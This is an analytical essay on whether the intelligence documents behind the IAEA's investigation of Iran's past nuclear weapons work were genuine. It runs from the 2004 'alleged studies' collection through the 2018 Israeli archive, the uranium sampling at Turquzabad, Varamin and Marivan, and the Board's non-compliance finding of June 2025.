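Throughout the investigation, Iran claimed that its enemies had forged the evidence against it. Outside the Iranian government, the fullest case for this came from Gareth Porter, an American journalist who wrote for the news agency IPS and other outlets and later published the book *Manufactured Crisis*. Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer who had led IAEA teams in Iraq, made many of the technical objections. Their main opponents were Olli Heinonen, who ran the agency's Safeguards Department until 2010, David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, and the governments that had provided the material.

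Both sides were advocates. Porter relied heavily on unnamed officials and treated almost every gap in the record as a sign of fabrication. Albright had good contacts inside the IAEA, and in 2012 Iran complained to the agency that his institute had "real time access" to confidential safeguards information.

Participants in the dispute often argued about three questions as if they were one. A document is genuine if the people who supposedly wrote it did so. Its content is true if the events it describes took place. It is usable if an inspectorate can properly base a decision on it, given its origin and the other evidence supporting it. A genuine report can be false because an engineer may exaggerate his progress to please a superior, while a spy service that has overheard a real conversation might forge a memo that describes it accurately, to avoid revealing the microphone. Inspectors may also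 be right to visit a workshop because of a document that they could not fairly cite in an accusation.

### Where the collection came from

The United States acquired the "alleged studies" documentation in 2004. Diplomats told The New York Sun that Washington had provided most of the material behind the IAEA's investigation (*Iran Rejects Link to Weapons Work, IAEA Says*). American officials first said that the documents came from the laptop of an Iranian who had worked on the project. A senior IAEA official told Porter (Common Dreams, 2009) that they later "walked back" this account and that there were "holes in the story". Albright's institute gave a different version, in which the wife of an Iranian agent of German intelligence smuggled the files out after he had been caught.

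Porter distrusted the second version too, because intelligence services don't normally confirm who their agents are, even after an arrest. Paul Pillar, who was the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East when the documents surfaced, told him that it "sounds unusual". But a government might change its story to hide either a forgery or a real source, so the change is weak evidence of whether the documents are genuine. It did leave outsiders without a settled chain of custody to examine.

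### The green salt flowsheet and the annotated letter

The flowsheet bore the name of an Iranian company, Kimia Maadan, and showed a small-scale process for turning uranium oxide into green salt. If genuine, it meant that a private company was planning uranium work outside Iran's declared programme. A one-page letter in Farsi, dated May 2003, seemed to connect the company to the missile project. In it, an engineering firm wrote to Kimia Maadan about a programmable controller, a device for running factory machinery. Someone had added handwritten notes mentioning the redesign of the missile's re-entry vehicle.

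In January 2008 Iran gave the agency a copy of the same letter without the notes. The next month Heinonen confirmed to member states that the two texts were otherwise identical, according to diplomats' notes that Porter quotes in Raw Story (2008). Porter's source close to the agency said some officials then wanted it to say publicly that it could not authenticate the collection.

Officials in Heinonen's department told Porter's contacts that Kimia Maadan had probably made several copies of the letter, and that someone had written on one of them. In August 2009 the agency also reported that the original letter "demonstrates a direct link between the relevant documentation and Iran". Porter correctly objected in his article for IPS that this confused the letter, which was about factory equipment, with the notes, the only incriminating part. A genuine letter shows that whoever supplied the annotated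 version had access to real Iranian correspondence, but a forger might have had that access too.

The clean copy doesn't settle the matter either, because Iran would have one whether an employee wrote the notes on another copy or a foreign service added them to a copy it had obtained. A senior IAEA official suggested to Porter that the Iranians might have whited out the notes, and then that there had been two originals. The agency could have checked the second idea by asking the engineering firm, but the official gave no sign that it had. Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador, said he had shown inspectors the original in January 2008, but that August the IAEA was still asking for originals of the company's letters and contracts because it had found inconsistencies in what Iran had supplied.

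A handwriting comparison might have settled the question, but the United States refused to allow one, telling people it briefed that Iranian security officers could identify the writer. If the notes were real, this was a good reason, since the writer or a colleague might have been the source. But a forger would also have wanted to prevent a comparison. According to Global Issues' *ElBaradei Foes Leak Stories to Pressure His Hand on Iran* (2009), Washington would not give the letter even to the IAEA, because ElBaradei had insisted on showing the documents to Iran and having them authenticated. Porter's other articles imply that the agency had a copy, so he may have meant that it could see the letter but not keep it or pass it on.

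Iran also denied that there was any link that the notes could support. Soltanieh's letter to ElBaradei, published in the IAEA's *Comunicación, fechada el 4 de septiembre de 2009* (2009), cites a written IAEA statement from May 2008. In it, the agency said it had not given or shown Iran any document that connected green salt administratively with the explosives tests or the re-entry vehicle. Soltanieh took this as proof that the collection was incoherent, but the statement covered only what the agency had been able to show Iran.

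Porter found two further oddities in the papers about Kimia Maadan. Iranian records that the agency accepted showed that the company was set up in May 2000 to build an ore-processing plant for the civilian Atomic Energy Organization. The organization had numbered the ore project 5.15, and the green salt papers carried the number 5.13. Porter concluded that a forger had copied the civilian numbering. But a real project for the same customer would also have had a number in that series, and the flowsheet would then point to undeclared work for the civilian organization rather than the military project that the provider described. The other oddity was a letter in which Kimia Maadan supposedly asked the missile team for a "technical opinion" on uranium equipment, though it is hard to see why missile engineers would have had one.

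#### A poor design

In its 2015 assessment, the IAEA called the design for making uranium salts "technically flawed and of low quality" compared with the designs Iran already had in its declared programme. The agency had known of flaws since at least February 2008, when Heinonen told member states about them.

The finding seems to support the critics, because Iran's declared programme had much better designs and its engineers had no obvious need for a bad one. An outsider who didn't know their abilities might easily have drawn something worse. Defenders can answer that secret projects often cut people off from colleagues who know more. Kimia Maadan had managed its ore work only because the Atomic Energy Organization gave it the drawings, so its staff might well have produced a poor design on their own. A well-funded intelligence service could also have found a chemist to produce a better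 fake.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a genuine design from such a company has a 40 per cent chance of being poor, and a forged one 60 per cent. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the flowsheet was genuine should lower that only to 40 per cent after learning that it was poor.

The missile drawings raise the same difficulty. The Washington Post reported in 2006 that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had run computer simulations of the re-entry vehicle designs and found that none would have worked. An IAEA official told Porter that Sandia had also doubted whether the drawings were genuine, but the evidence for this is thin. In the IPS article, an unnamed senior official said the Post had reported that three laboratories examined the documents and one doubted them. The Post's reporter told Porter that she had never written this.

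In 2015 the IAEA did not say whether the flowsheet was genuine and did not mention the letter. It found no hidden fuel cycle, and it judged that the Gchine mine, a suspected source of uranium for the secret work, could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006. If there was a green salt project, it probably never got far.

### The missing classification marks

Soltanieh told inspectors in Tehran in the spring of 2008 that none of the supposedly top-secret military papers had security markings, and that letters from defence ministry officials lacked government seals. He said he repeated this many times at the Board and that nobody challenged him. The agency's May 2008 report mentioned only Iran's complaint that the documents were incomplete and varied in structure.

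A senior official who spoke to Porter anonymously confirmed that the markings were missing. "It's not a killer argument," he said, because the states that provided the documents might have removed the markings. Porter replied that no service would remove marks that would help prove its documents authentic. But a service might remove a stamp or copy number that would show Iran which office had lost the paper, and providers routinely remove such details when they sanitise intelligence.

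The agency could have asked the providers whether they had removed any confidentiality markings. If they had, the missing markings would not have suggested forgery, but otherwise the agency would have had to explain why Iranian officials had left their most sensitive letters unmarked. "We don't know whether the original letters were marked confidential or not," the official said, so it seems that by 2009 either nobody had asked or the answer had not reached him. The agency later questioned its main provider about the documents' origin but did not publish the answers. Its 2015 assessment does not mention markings.

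Iran's complaints were not entirely consistent. In 2011 IRNA, its state news agency, argued that anyone could produce "seals, signatures and official headers in Farsi", which suggests that at least some of the papers had them. Missing marks are a reason to doubt a paper, but they don't show that the research it describes never happened.

### The neutron initiator paper

According to IPS's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery*, ElBaradei wrote in his memoirs that Israel gave the IAEA several documents directly in the summer of 2009. One was a two-page paper in Farsi describing a four-year programme to develop a neutron initiator, the part of an implosion bomb that supplies a burst of neutrons to start the chain reaction just as the core is most tightly compressed.

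Kelley says that ElBaradei did not find the paper credible, because it had no chain of custody, no identifiable source and no official markings. This secondhand account fits ElBaradei's memoirs, where he wrote of the documents from the United States that "no one knew if any of this was real".

The paper mattered because it concerned work after 2003. American intelligence had concluded in 2007 that Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003, and Israel wanted to overturn that conclusion. That motive is a reason to test the paper carefully, but it doesn't show that the paper is false, because it also gave Israel the strongest reason to look for real evidence of later work.

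The agency used the information without vouching for the paper. Its 2015 assessment said that a member state had reported a four-year programme, beginning around 2006, to validate the design of a neutron source driven by shock waves. Iran denied doing any such work, practical or theoretical. It confirmed that one institution had used equipment called a plasma focus to produce short neutron pulses, and it showed inspectors the research there on 9 October 2015.

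The agency drew no conclusion on this. Its general finding that the later activities were uncoordinated makes a large programme after 2003 unlikely, but the paper might still be a genuine proposal that Iran never carried out.

### The Parchin chamber and Danilenko

According to the agency, the steel cylinder that Iran installed at Parchin in 2000 could contain a blast of 70 kilograms of explosives, enough for some hydrodynamic experiments, which test how materials flow when explosives compress them. A publication by Vyacheslav Danilenko, a Ukrainian expert who had worked at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute, helped the agency identify the chamber.

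Danilenko denied having helped with any weapon. He told Radio Free Europe in November 2011 that he understood "absolutely nothing in nuclear physics" and had worked in Iran only on making diamonds with explosives, according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim*. He had an obvious interest in denying it, but he could have been telling the truth about his own work while Iranian engineers used his published designs for something else.

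Kelley objected that a full test of a bomb design would use far more explosive than the cylinder could hold, and that weapons scientists do such tests outdoors on firing tables. He also said that experiments on setting off an explosive at many points at once did not need a chamber. But the agency had said only that a capacity of 70 kilograms was suitable for hydrodynamic experiments in general, which include tests on parts of a design or on scaled-down models that use less explosive. A country that wanted to hide its work from satellites would also have had a reason to test indoors. Kelley's objections weaken the claim that the cylinder was essential to a bomb programme more than the claim that Iran might have used it for one.

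He also pointed out that Danilenko had said he was still designing his chamber in 2000, by which time Iran had supposedly already installed one. Porter added that the last chamber Danilenko patented was designed for only 10 kilograms of explosive. If both men are right, Danilenko probably did not design the Parchin cylinder, but that would make it less likely that the cylinder was for making diamonds.

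According to Albright's institute, Danilenko offered his expertise to an Iranian embassy in 1995, and the man who gave him a contract later headed the Physics Research Centre, which the IAEA linked to weapons work. Porter answered that the man was then at Sharif University, a natural place for diamond research because it was to become Iran's centre for nanotechnology. This reply is weak because the nanotechnology institute he cites dates from 2005. But Albright conceded that the IAEA had not shown that Danilenko was involved with the chamber. Unnamed diplomats told the Associated Press that Danilenko's business partner had told investigators he helped to build a large steel chamber, though Porter argued that it could have been for diamonds.

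#### The paper on the explosives experiment

Much of the suspicion about Danilenko came from a document describing the 2003 experiment with a hemisphere of high explosive. A member state gave it to the agency in 2008. Albright told Porter that the state was "probably" Israel. Around the same time, an intelligence source showed the document to the magazine Jane's International Defence Review, which reported that it contradicted the American finding of 2007. According to Porter, the state that supplied the document later supplied the claim about the cylinder.

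The experimenters had supposedly monitored the explosion with fibre-optic cables, and Danilenko had helped to write a paper on that technique in 1992. The agency treated the match between the document and his publications as evidence that the document was genuine. Porter noted that the paper was available online, so a forger could have used it to create the match, which is therefore weak evidence. According to Albright, Heinonen gave much more weight to a related document obtained in 2008, and told him that it had confirmed his trust in the earlier collection. Albright thought this document probably came from Israel. If so, it counts as confirmation only if Israel had not already seen the American files.

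#### What inspectors found

In Iran's public defence, IRNA wrote in 2011 that inspectors had already visited Parchin and found that the supposed steel boxes were metal toilets. This did not address the claim, because those visits, in 2005, had not included the building in question.

When Amano entered the building in September 2015, he found no chamber, but he saw a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that seemed incomplete. The agency's samples and satellite pictures did not support Iran's account of the building, so that account is probably false. This does not show that Iran used the chamber to test bomb parts or that Danilenko designed it, and the agency did not reach either conclusion.

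### The yield graph

In 2012, officials leaked to the Associated Press a graph that they presented as Iranian computer modelling of a nuclear explosion. One curve showed the power of the explosion over time, and the other showed the energy it had released, which came to about 50 kilotons, more than three times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

The physicists Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two curves could not belong to the same explosion. The total energy released has to equal the area under the power curve, but on this graph the two differed by a factor of nearly a million. For example, an explosion that releases 50 kilotons in a tenth of a microsecond has an average power of 500 million kilotons per second. If the power curve showed an average a million times higher or lower than that, at least one of the curves or its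 labels would have to be wrong.

The error is weak evidence of who drew the graph. Critics took it as a sign of a crude fake, but real engineers also mislabel axes and mix up units, and an intelligence service that wanted to frame Iran could have asked a physicist to check the graph. However, forgers can also be careless. The forger of the Niger papers had not checked who was foreign minister. Because of the error, the graph was not proof of skill in weapons design. It also showed an ordinary textbook calculation, which someone could produce without access to a secret Iranian programme.

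The IAEA has not publicly endorsed or rejected the graph, and its 2015 assessment of Iran's modelling does not mention it. Some of the modelling information from member states overlapped with published Iranian papers. Iran said the papers on neutron calculations came from one researcher's doctoral work, and showed inspectors his thesis in April 2015. If the same researcher also did secret calculations, that would explain the overlap without a forgery.

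### Operation Merlin

In early 2000 a Russian scientist working for the CIA left drawings of part of a nuclear weapon at Iran's mission in Vienna. The drawings showed a high-voltage block, the unit that sets off a bomb's detonators at the same instant, and the CIA had deliberately put flaws in them. The operation, known as Merlin, was meant to make Iranian engineers waste time on a design that would not work.

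New York Times reporter James Risen described the operation in his 2006 book *State of War*. The American government later prosecuted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who had handled the scientist, for giving Risen the information. At Sterling's trial in Virginia in January 2015, prosecutors presented declassified CIA cables about the operation, and CIA officers and the scientist testified. The jury convicted Sterling. The trial publicly confirmed that the CIA had given Iran flawed bomb drawings, although the agency disputed Risen's suggestion that the operation might have helped Iran.

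Inspectors cannot solve this problem by finding an original. If they found such a drawing in an Iranian government safe, they would know that Iran had held it and could document its chain of custody from the safe onwards, but they would not know that a foreign service had put it into Iran's mailbox. If that service then tipped them off about the drawing, it would be directing them to its own plant. A different service could also direct them to it innocently, if one of its agents had copied the drawing in Tehran.

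The IAEA had information that Iran had developed fast detonators and a high-voltage system for firing them in 2002 and 2003. The Merlin drawing covered the same part of a bomb. No public evidence connects the drawing to that work, and Iran says its defence ministry developed the detonators to make conventional explosives safer. But inspectors assessing a drawing of a firing unit in Iran would need to know whether the CIA had supplied it.

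Bloomberg reported in February 2015, citing diplomats, that the agency would probably review the intelligence it had received on Iran. In the same report, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, warned that a hostile intelligence service might plant incriminating evidence for inspectors to find. The agency's final assessment that December mentions neither the operation nor a review, so it is unclear how the agency responded.

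Merlin refutes the argument that a responsible government would never manufacture weapons documents, but it does not show that anyone planted the documents in the Iran file. The CIA sent its drawings to Iran, whereas the disputed papers supposedly came out of Iran. An inspectorate could ask each provider to state in confidence whether it had ever passed designs or equipment to the inspected state. Providers might refuse or lie, but one caught lying would find it harder to persuade inspectors again.

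### The best case on each side

The critics' best argument concerns the documents that connect ordinary technology to a bomb. The agency could confirm that a letter existed, a workshop had the right machines or an expert had been in Iran. But it couldn't confirm the handwritten notes, the neutron plan or the purpose of the cylinder, and without these much of the rest could have been civilian or conventional military work. Those were also the parts a forger would need to add. When Iran accused the United States of supplying forgeries in 2009, an American official answered that "the IAEA itself accepted the material as credible", according to Space War's *US offering forged intelligence on bomb studies*. That defence was circular, because the agency had based its view partly on American documents.

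Kelley's view deserves more weight than a partisan outsider's because he had worked with weapons and run inspections for the IAEA. He told Porter that "we've been taken for a ride on this whole thing". But it is harder to show that evidence was forged than to cast doubt on how it was interpreted, and neither Kelley nor Porter identified a forger or produced a forged original.

The defenders' best argument is that the critics need a new explanation for each item. A forger, or several working together, would have had to produce consistent engineering reports, choose workshops that inspectors later found to match the descriptions and anticipate what Iran would admit. The agency also concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear device, despite Iran's denial. Iran could have helped its case by letting inspectors interview the people named in the documents, but it refused. Reuters reported in *Iran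 says docs on suspected nuclear bomb research 'forged'* (2014) that Iran said in December 2014 it had given the agency evidence that the documents were forged and full of errors. The agency's final assessment a year later contains no finding that any document was forged.

The defenders' argument is strong for the collection as a whole but much weaker for any single document. The project could have existed even if one document was forged, so evidence for the project does not authenticate every document.

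### What inspectors could rely on

An inspectorate needs less evidence to ask a question than to demand entry to a military site, and much less than to tell its governing body that a state has worked on a weapon. It can use a doubtful document to ask a question that would still be reasonable if the document were false. Before accusing a state, it should have evidence that it can check and that the state can respond to.

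| Item | Is it genuine? | Is the content true? | What it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimia Maadan letter | The letter is; the handwritten notes are unverified | The link to the missile project is unconfirmed | A request to interview staff and compare handwriting |
| Green salt flowsheet | Unverified | The design was poor, and the agency found no hidden fuel cycle | Questions about the company and the Gchine mine |
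| Neutron initiator paper | Unverified, with no chain of custody | Left open | Questions about neutron research |
| Paper on the 2003 explosives experiment | Unverified | Iran had relevant technology but denies the experiment | Questions about Danilenko's work |
| Claims about the Parchin cylinder | Mostly images and reports, not one document | A cylinder was probably there; its use is unknown | A request to visit the building |
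| Yield graph | Unverified | The graph has a large error, but the agency believes that Iran did some modelling | Very little by itself |

In 2011 the agency went beyond asking questions, and Amano published an annex that included the neutron and explosives claims. According to Porter, ElBaradei had resisted American and European pressure to publish a similar annex in 2009. Porter also cites an unnamed former IAEA official, who said Amano told colleagues he had promised Washington to publish the annex in return for support in his election. This second-hand account is weak evidence for so serious a charge.

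Under a stricter rule, the agency would have used providers' documents only to decide where to look, and reported only what its inspectors had confirmed themselves. That would have worked fairly well at Parchin, where the agency had satellite pictures and samples of its own. But it would have had little to report on the computer modelling, because there was no building to visit or surfaces to swab.

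## From a seized archive to lost access: Iran, 2018 to 2026

In 2018 Israeli agents took a large collection of records on Iran's past nuclear weapons work out of Tehran, and Israel passed it to the IAEA, whose Board had ended its consideration of that work in 2015. American officials had given changing accounts of where earlier documents came from, but Israel announced how it had obtained these. Outsiders still had to rely on Israel's account of how the records were handled before they reached the agency.

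The agency has not publicly discussed the archive, according to the Arms Control Association. Its officials said only that they review and check whatever member states provide. An American official, Andrea Thompson, confirmed in March 2019 that the agency was evaluating the papers. But the agency could use the archive without vouching for it, because the papers identified places where inspectors could take environmental samples. If the samples contain processed uranium where a state has declared none, the state has to explain it even if the archive is false.

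Inspectors also had a better right of entry than in 2012, when Iran kept them out of the building at Parchin. Since January 2016 Iran had provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit places a state has not declared. Iran stopped applying it on 23 February 2021, so the agency had about three years to request such visits using the archive.

### Turquzabad

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged the agency in a speech to the UN General Assembly to inspect a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. From early November, commercial satellite images showed scraping and landscaping there. The agency asked Iran about the site in January 2019, and Iran answered that it held nothing undeclared. Inspectors took samples in February, so Netanyahu's public naming of the site had given Iran about five months to clean it.

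The cleaning left some uranium particles behind. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a February report to the Board, the samples contained several kinds. Some had the natural mix of isotopes but had been chemically processed. Others were slightly depleted, meaning they had less of the isotope a bomb needs than natural uranium has. Others were slightly enriched and contained traces of uranium-236, which forms in reactors. The agency concluded that containers kept at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both.

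Iranian officials first suggested that a private company had once stored equipment from a uranium mine there. That could explain processed natural uranium, but not the enriched or depleted particles, because mining and milling do not change the mix of isotopes. In 2022 Iran said a third party might have contaminated the site as sabotage, but offered no evidence at the time.

Iran and the agency also disagree about the containers. The agency believes that Iranian crews dismantled some on the spot and took others away intact in 2018 to a place it does not know. In August 2023 Iran said that its crews had dismantled all of them and promised information on where the pieces went, but it had not supplied any by February 2025.

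### Varamin

In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places, Varamin and a site it calls Marivan. Iran refused. The Board passed a resolution in June calling on Iran to cooperate, and in August Iran and the agency agreed on visits to both. Inspectors took samples at Varamin that month and found processed uranium consistent with conversion, the chemical work that turns ore into compounds a nuclear plant can use.

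The agency believes Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant between 1999 and 2003. Workers there milled uranium ore and turned it into oxide. They also made small laboratory quantities of green salt and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Most of the buildings were demolished in 2004.

Iran said the plant had extracted sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical, until the business became unprofitable in 2004, and that it had altered only one building. The agency replied that satellite images and its samples did not fit this account. Iran answered that not finding sodium sulphate in 2020 does not prove that nobody made it there before 2004. That is true, but Iran's explanation would still not account for the uranium.

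In 2015 the agency had seen no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted late. The finding changes that assessment and makes it more believable that Iran was doing undeclared work of the kind shown in the disputed green salt flowsheet, though it doesn't authenticate the flowsheet.

The agency's account also has a gap. The agency thinks containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad but concedes that the work at Varamin cannot explain the enriched and depleted uranium particles found at Turquzabad. Some of that uranium must have come from somewhere else. In its reply, Iran mentioned uranium enriched up to 18 per cent and pointed out that the agency had no explanation for it either.

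### Marivan

In its 2015 assessment, the agency had placed the 2003 explosives experiment at Marivan. The site has an explosives test area with bunkers and a support area with buildings. Iran said it had used the bunkers to defuse old munitions.

Inspectors found particles of depleted uranium there in 2020. Iran at first suggested sabotage. It also said that another country had run a mine at the site until 1994, and in 2023 it gave the agency more information about the mine's chemical laboratory. In May 2023 the agency accepted that the laboratory was a possible source of the particles and said the matter was "no longer outstanding". Depleted uranium has ordinary uses, such as radiation shielding, so a laboratory could have had some.

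The agency still believed that Iran had conducted explosives tests with protective shielding at Marivan, to prepare for using neutron detectors, and that Iran had planned to use nuclear material. It based this view on other evidence, including photographs of what appeared to be housings for the detectors. Iran said that some of the photographs were fabricated.

According to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, the inspectors did not get into the control bunker on their visit, and Iran later demolished it. Iran said that scavengers had pulled down an abandoned building in the support area for scrap iron, and that the agency's head of safeguards had agreed on the spot that this was not a clean-up.

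### Lavisan-Shian

In 2004 IAEA inspectors visited Lavisan-Shian, the Tehran military research site that Iran cleared in 2003 and 2004, but the agency took no useful samples there. In 2021 it decided that returning would have no value.

The agency nevertheless concluded that people at the site had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to make flakes and then treated the flakes with chemicals, at least twice. It gave Iran this assessment in January 2022. It also told Iran that it was closing the question because Iran was not supplying information, crews had levelled the site, and too much time had passed. Iran says that Tehran's municipality took the land for an expressway and that the agency settled the matter in 2004.

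The agency had one relevant piece of evidence from its own measurements. Between 1995 and 2000 Iran had made uranium metal in undeclared experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran. In 2015 the agency judged an apparent shortfall in the laboratory's uranium to be within normal measurement error. In March 2022 Iran dissolved metal and waste from the laboratory at another plant. Inspectors measured the uranium in solution and found less than the 302.7 kilograms Iran had declared.

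Iran corrected the other plant's accounts in February 2024, but this moved the gap back to the laboratory, because if less uranium had left there as waste, more of what went into the experiments was missing. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement error could not explain the difference. Iran replied that the laboratory's material had been under the agency's seal since 2003. But the experiments had ended in 2000, and a seal applied in 2003 is no evidence of what left the laboratory before then.

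The evidence for this shortfall does not depend on the archive, but it doesn't show where the missing metal went. The agency could not establish that the disc came from the laboratory, and told Iran that it could not rule out that someone had melted the disc down and recast it.

| Place | What inspectors found themselves | What rests mainly on documents, photographs or other information | Iran's explanation |
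|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Natural, enriched and depleted uranium particles, 2019 | Which containers came from where | Industrial storage; sabotage |
| Varamin | Processed natural uranium, 2020 | The plant's dates, scale and equipment | Sodium sulphate works; sabotage |
| Marivan | Depleted uranium particles, 2020 | Explosives tests and plans for neutron detectors | A foreign-run mine with a laboratory; munitions disposal |
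| Lavisan-Shian | Nothing at the site; a shortfall at a laboratory elsewhere | The drilling of the uranium disc and its purpose | Land cleared for a road |

### What the particles prove

Inspectors sampled three places and found particles of processed uranium at all three, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 5 per cent of disused Iranian sites would contain such particles for some ordinary reason, and that inspectors would find them 70 per cent of the time at a cleaned site where Iran had handled uranium. If the tips were made up and named sites at random, the chance of three finds would be 0.05³, or 0.000125. If the tips were true, it would be 0.7³, or 0.343, which is about 2,700 times as high.

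But a forger would not pick sites at random. A forger who already knew that a place was contaminated, perhaps from an old mine, could write a false story around it, and one with agents in Tehran could bring uranium to the site. The three finds therefore rule out luck, but not a forgery planned in either of these ways.

Iran's claim of sabotage is not absurd, since Israel had shown that its agents could operate in Tehran. But a saboteur at Turquzabad would have needed several kinds of uranium. According to Iran's own summary of the agency's case, the agency also matched particles from Turquzabad to particles from the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, so the saboteur would probably have needed material from there too. Sabotage would also not explain why the scraping began weeks after Netanyahu's speech. Iran said that a tenant had made minor changes to the ground at the landlord's request before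 handing the property back. It told the agency's head of safeguards on 28 May 2025 that it had found traces of sabotage, and offered more documents later.

Iran has access to the records, owners and workers at these sites, and the agency does not. The samples gave the agency reason to ask for that access even if the archive was forged. The agency was in a weaker position in 2008, when Iran could answer questions about a document by disputing its authenticity.

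### The report of 31 May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, by then Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment by the following spring, and he sent it on 31 May 2025. The IAEA says the report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), is based on "all safeguards-relevant information available", which covers samples, accounts, satellite pictures and members' intelligence.

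The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, according to passages quoted by The Jakarta Post (2025). It also concluded that three of the four sites, "and other possible related locations", had been part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from that programme at Turquzabad between 2009 and 2018. The agency found no credible sign that Iran was running such a programme in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also concludes from the agency's report that there were clear past violations but no evidence of a current illicit programme.

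Albright and colleagues report that the agency now believed Iran had made neutron sources from uranium at Lavisan-Shian in 2003, built them into small-scale implosion systems and tested these with explosives. The agency also believed that four explosives tests at Marivan that year had used full-size hemispherical systems. In 2015 it had left both matters open.

The agency could not have learned this from swabs. It found no uranium at Lavisan-Shian, had accepted that the particles at Marivan might have an innocent source, and could not learn the shape of an explosive charge from particles in the soil. Albright and colleagues list similar details about Varamin that only records could supply. They say Iranian workers sorted the plant's equipment into 13 shipping containers by how contaminated it was, and marked five of them as essential.

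Thus the inspectors themselves gathered most of the evidence that Iran had undeclared uranium, but the case that the uranium belonged to a weapons programme depends much more on documents and photographs, many of them from Israel. The agency may have had good reasons to believe them, since it had compared them with its own files for seven years. But it has not published that comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the new detail comes from the archive alone.

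### The non-compliance finding of 12 June 2025

Grossi told the Board that unless Iran helped resolve the open questions, the agency could not give an assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful (UN News (2025)). On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement (UN Geneva (2025)). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW.

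France, Germany, Britain and the United States, which had sponsored the resolution, said in a joint statement that the questions had been open for more than six years (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025).

The Board found Iran in breach because of its "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several places. The finding is in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution with the same title as the February report. The Board did not find that Iran had built or tried to build a weapon. It put the agency's conclusions about a structured programme in the preamble, which records what members noted, rather than among its own findings.

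This makes the legal finding better supported than the history behind it. The agency had itself observed that Iran refused access for seven months in 2020, removed buildings and gave explanations that did not fit the samples. Even a member who doubted the archive could vote for the finding on that evidence. Iran had a duty to answer only if the agency had a fair reason to ask, and the particles found at Varamin and Turquzabad were reason enough.

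The preamble is less careful than the report. It names Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as places where Iran failed to declare material, then states that "these undeclared locations" were part of the structured programme. As Albright and colleagues read the report, the programme's sites were Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and Turquzabad was used later for storage. The error has little legal effect, but it includes Turquzabad, the site with the best samples, in a claim that rests mainly on documents.

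The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. It deferred its formal report to the Council.

### Iran's objections

Iran answered the May report within four days in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a note the agency circulated to all members at Iran's request.

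Iran's main legal argument was that the Board had closed all questions about the past in December 2015. The Board did end its consideration of possible weapons work then, but it did not release Iran from its duty to declare nuclear material, and the agency found the uranium particles only in 2019 and 2020. The argument has more force against the passages on neutron sources and implosion tests, because these returned to subjects from the closed file. Iran also complained that the agency had written about four places when only two were still open, but the Board had asked about "past and present outstanding issues", which covers all four.

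Iran also argued that the agency may rely only on verified and uncontested sources, and that information from Israel could not qualify because Israel had attacked Iranian facilities, killed Iranian scientists and not joined the NPT. No safeguards rule requires a source to be friendly, and an inspectorate that refused tips from an inspected state's enemies would get very few. Israel's hostility is a reason to test its information, which the agency had done at three of the four places.

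Iran's fairest complaint is about procedure. Iran said it first learned of several charges from the report itself, including the claims about neutron sources, hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin, and matching particles at the laboratory and Turquzabad. If so, the agency published serious accusations before Iran could answer them. Iran weakened the complaint by also listing the uranium metal disc as a new charge, since the agency had given Iran its assessment of the disc in January 2022. Iran also denied ever receiving detailed information about the agency's first questions, though the agency says it provided that information.

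The blog Soldier of the Pen (2025), by a former long-time staff member and consultant of the agency's Safeguards Department, calls Iran's charge of political bias unjustified but says some points in Iran's reply "ring true".

### The complaint that the agency was too slow

Other critics thought the agency had made too little of the archive. In an August 2019 monograph, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal, accused the agency's leaders of hesitating to examine Iranian activities for fear that the evidence could bring the deal down. FDD (2019) also faulted the agency for explaining so little about its inspections.

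The complaint about secrecy was fair, but the one about hesitation came six months after inspectors had sampled Turquzabad. The result became public only in November 2019, when the agency's acting head, Cornel Feruta, told a special meeting of the Board about processed uranium at an undeclared place. The agency had spent the interval on laboratory work and Iran's explanations, and an early announcement could have warned Iran about the questions to come. But the silence also let critics assume that nothing was happening.

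The gap between the visit to Turquzabad in February 2019 and the requests for access to Varamin and Marivan in January 2020 is harder to defend. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran began cleaning up Marivan in 2019. The agency may have needed the time to check the documents, since a request based on a false document would have damaged its credibility when it made the next request. Outsiders cannot judge the delay without knowing which documents Israel handed over, when it did so, and what the agency did with them.

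Albright and colleagues also objected in 2025 that the agency had looked at only four sites when the archive describes about fifteen other major ones. They wanted a full history of the weapons programme, and thought it misleading to suggest that organised work had simply ended in 2003. But the agency's job in this investigation was to find undeclared nuclear material, and inspectors would have learned little about such material from a site where engineers had only made drawings or tested electronics.

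### Spying on the inspectors, and accusations against them

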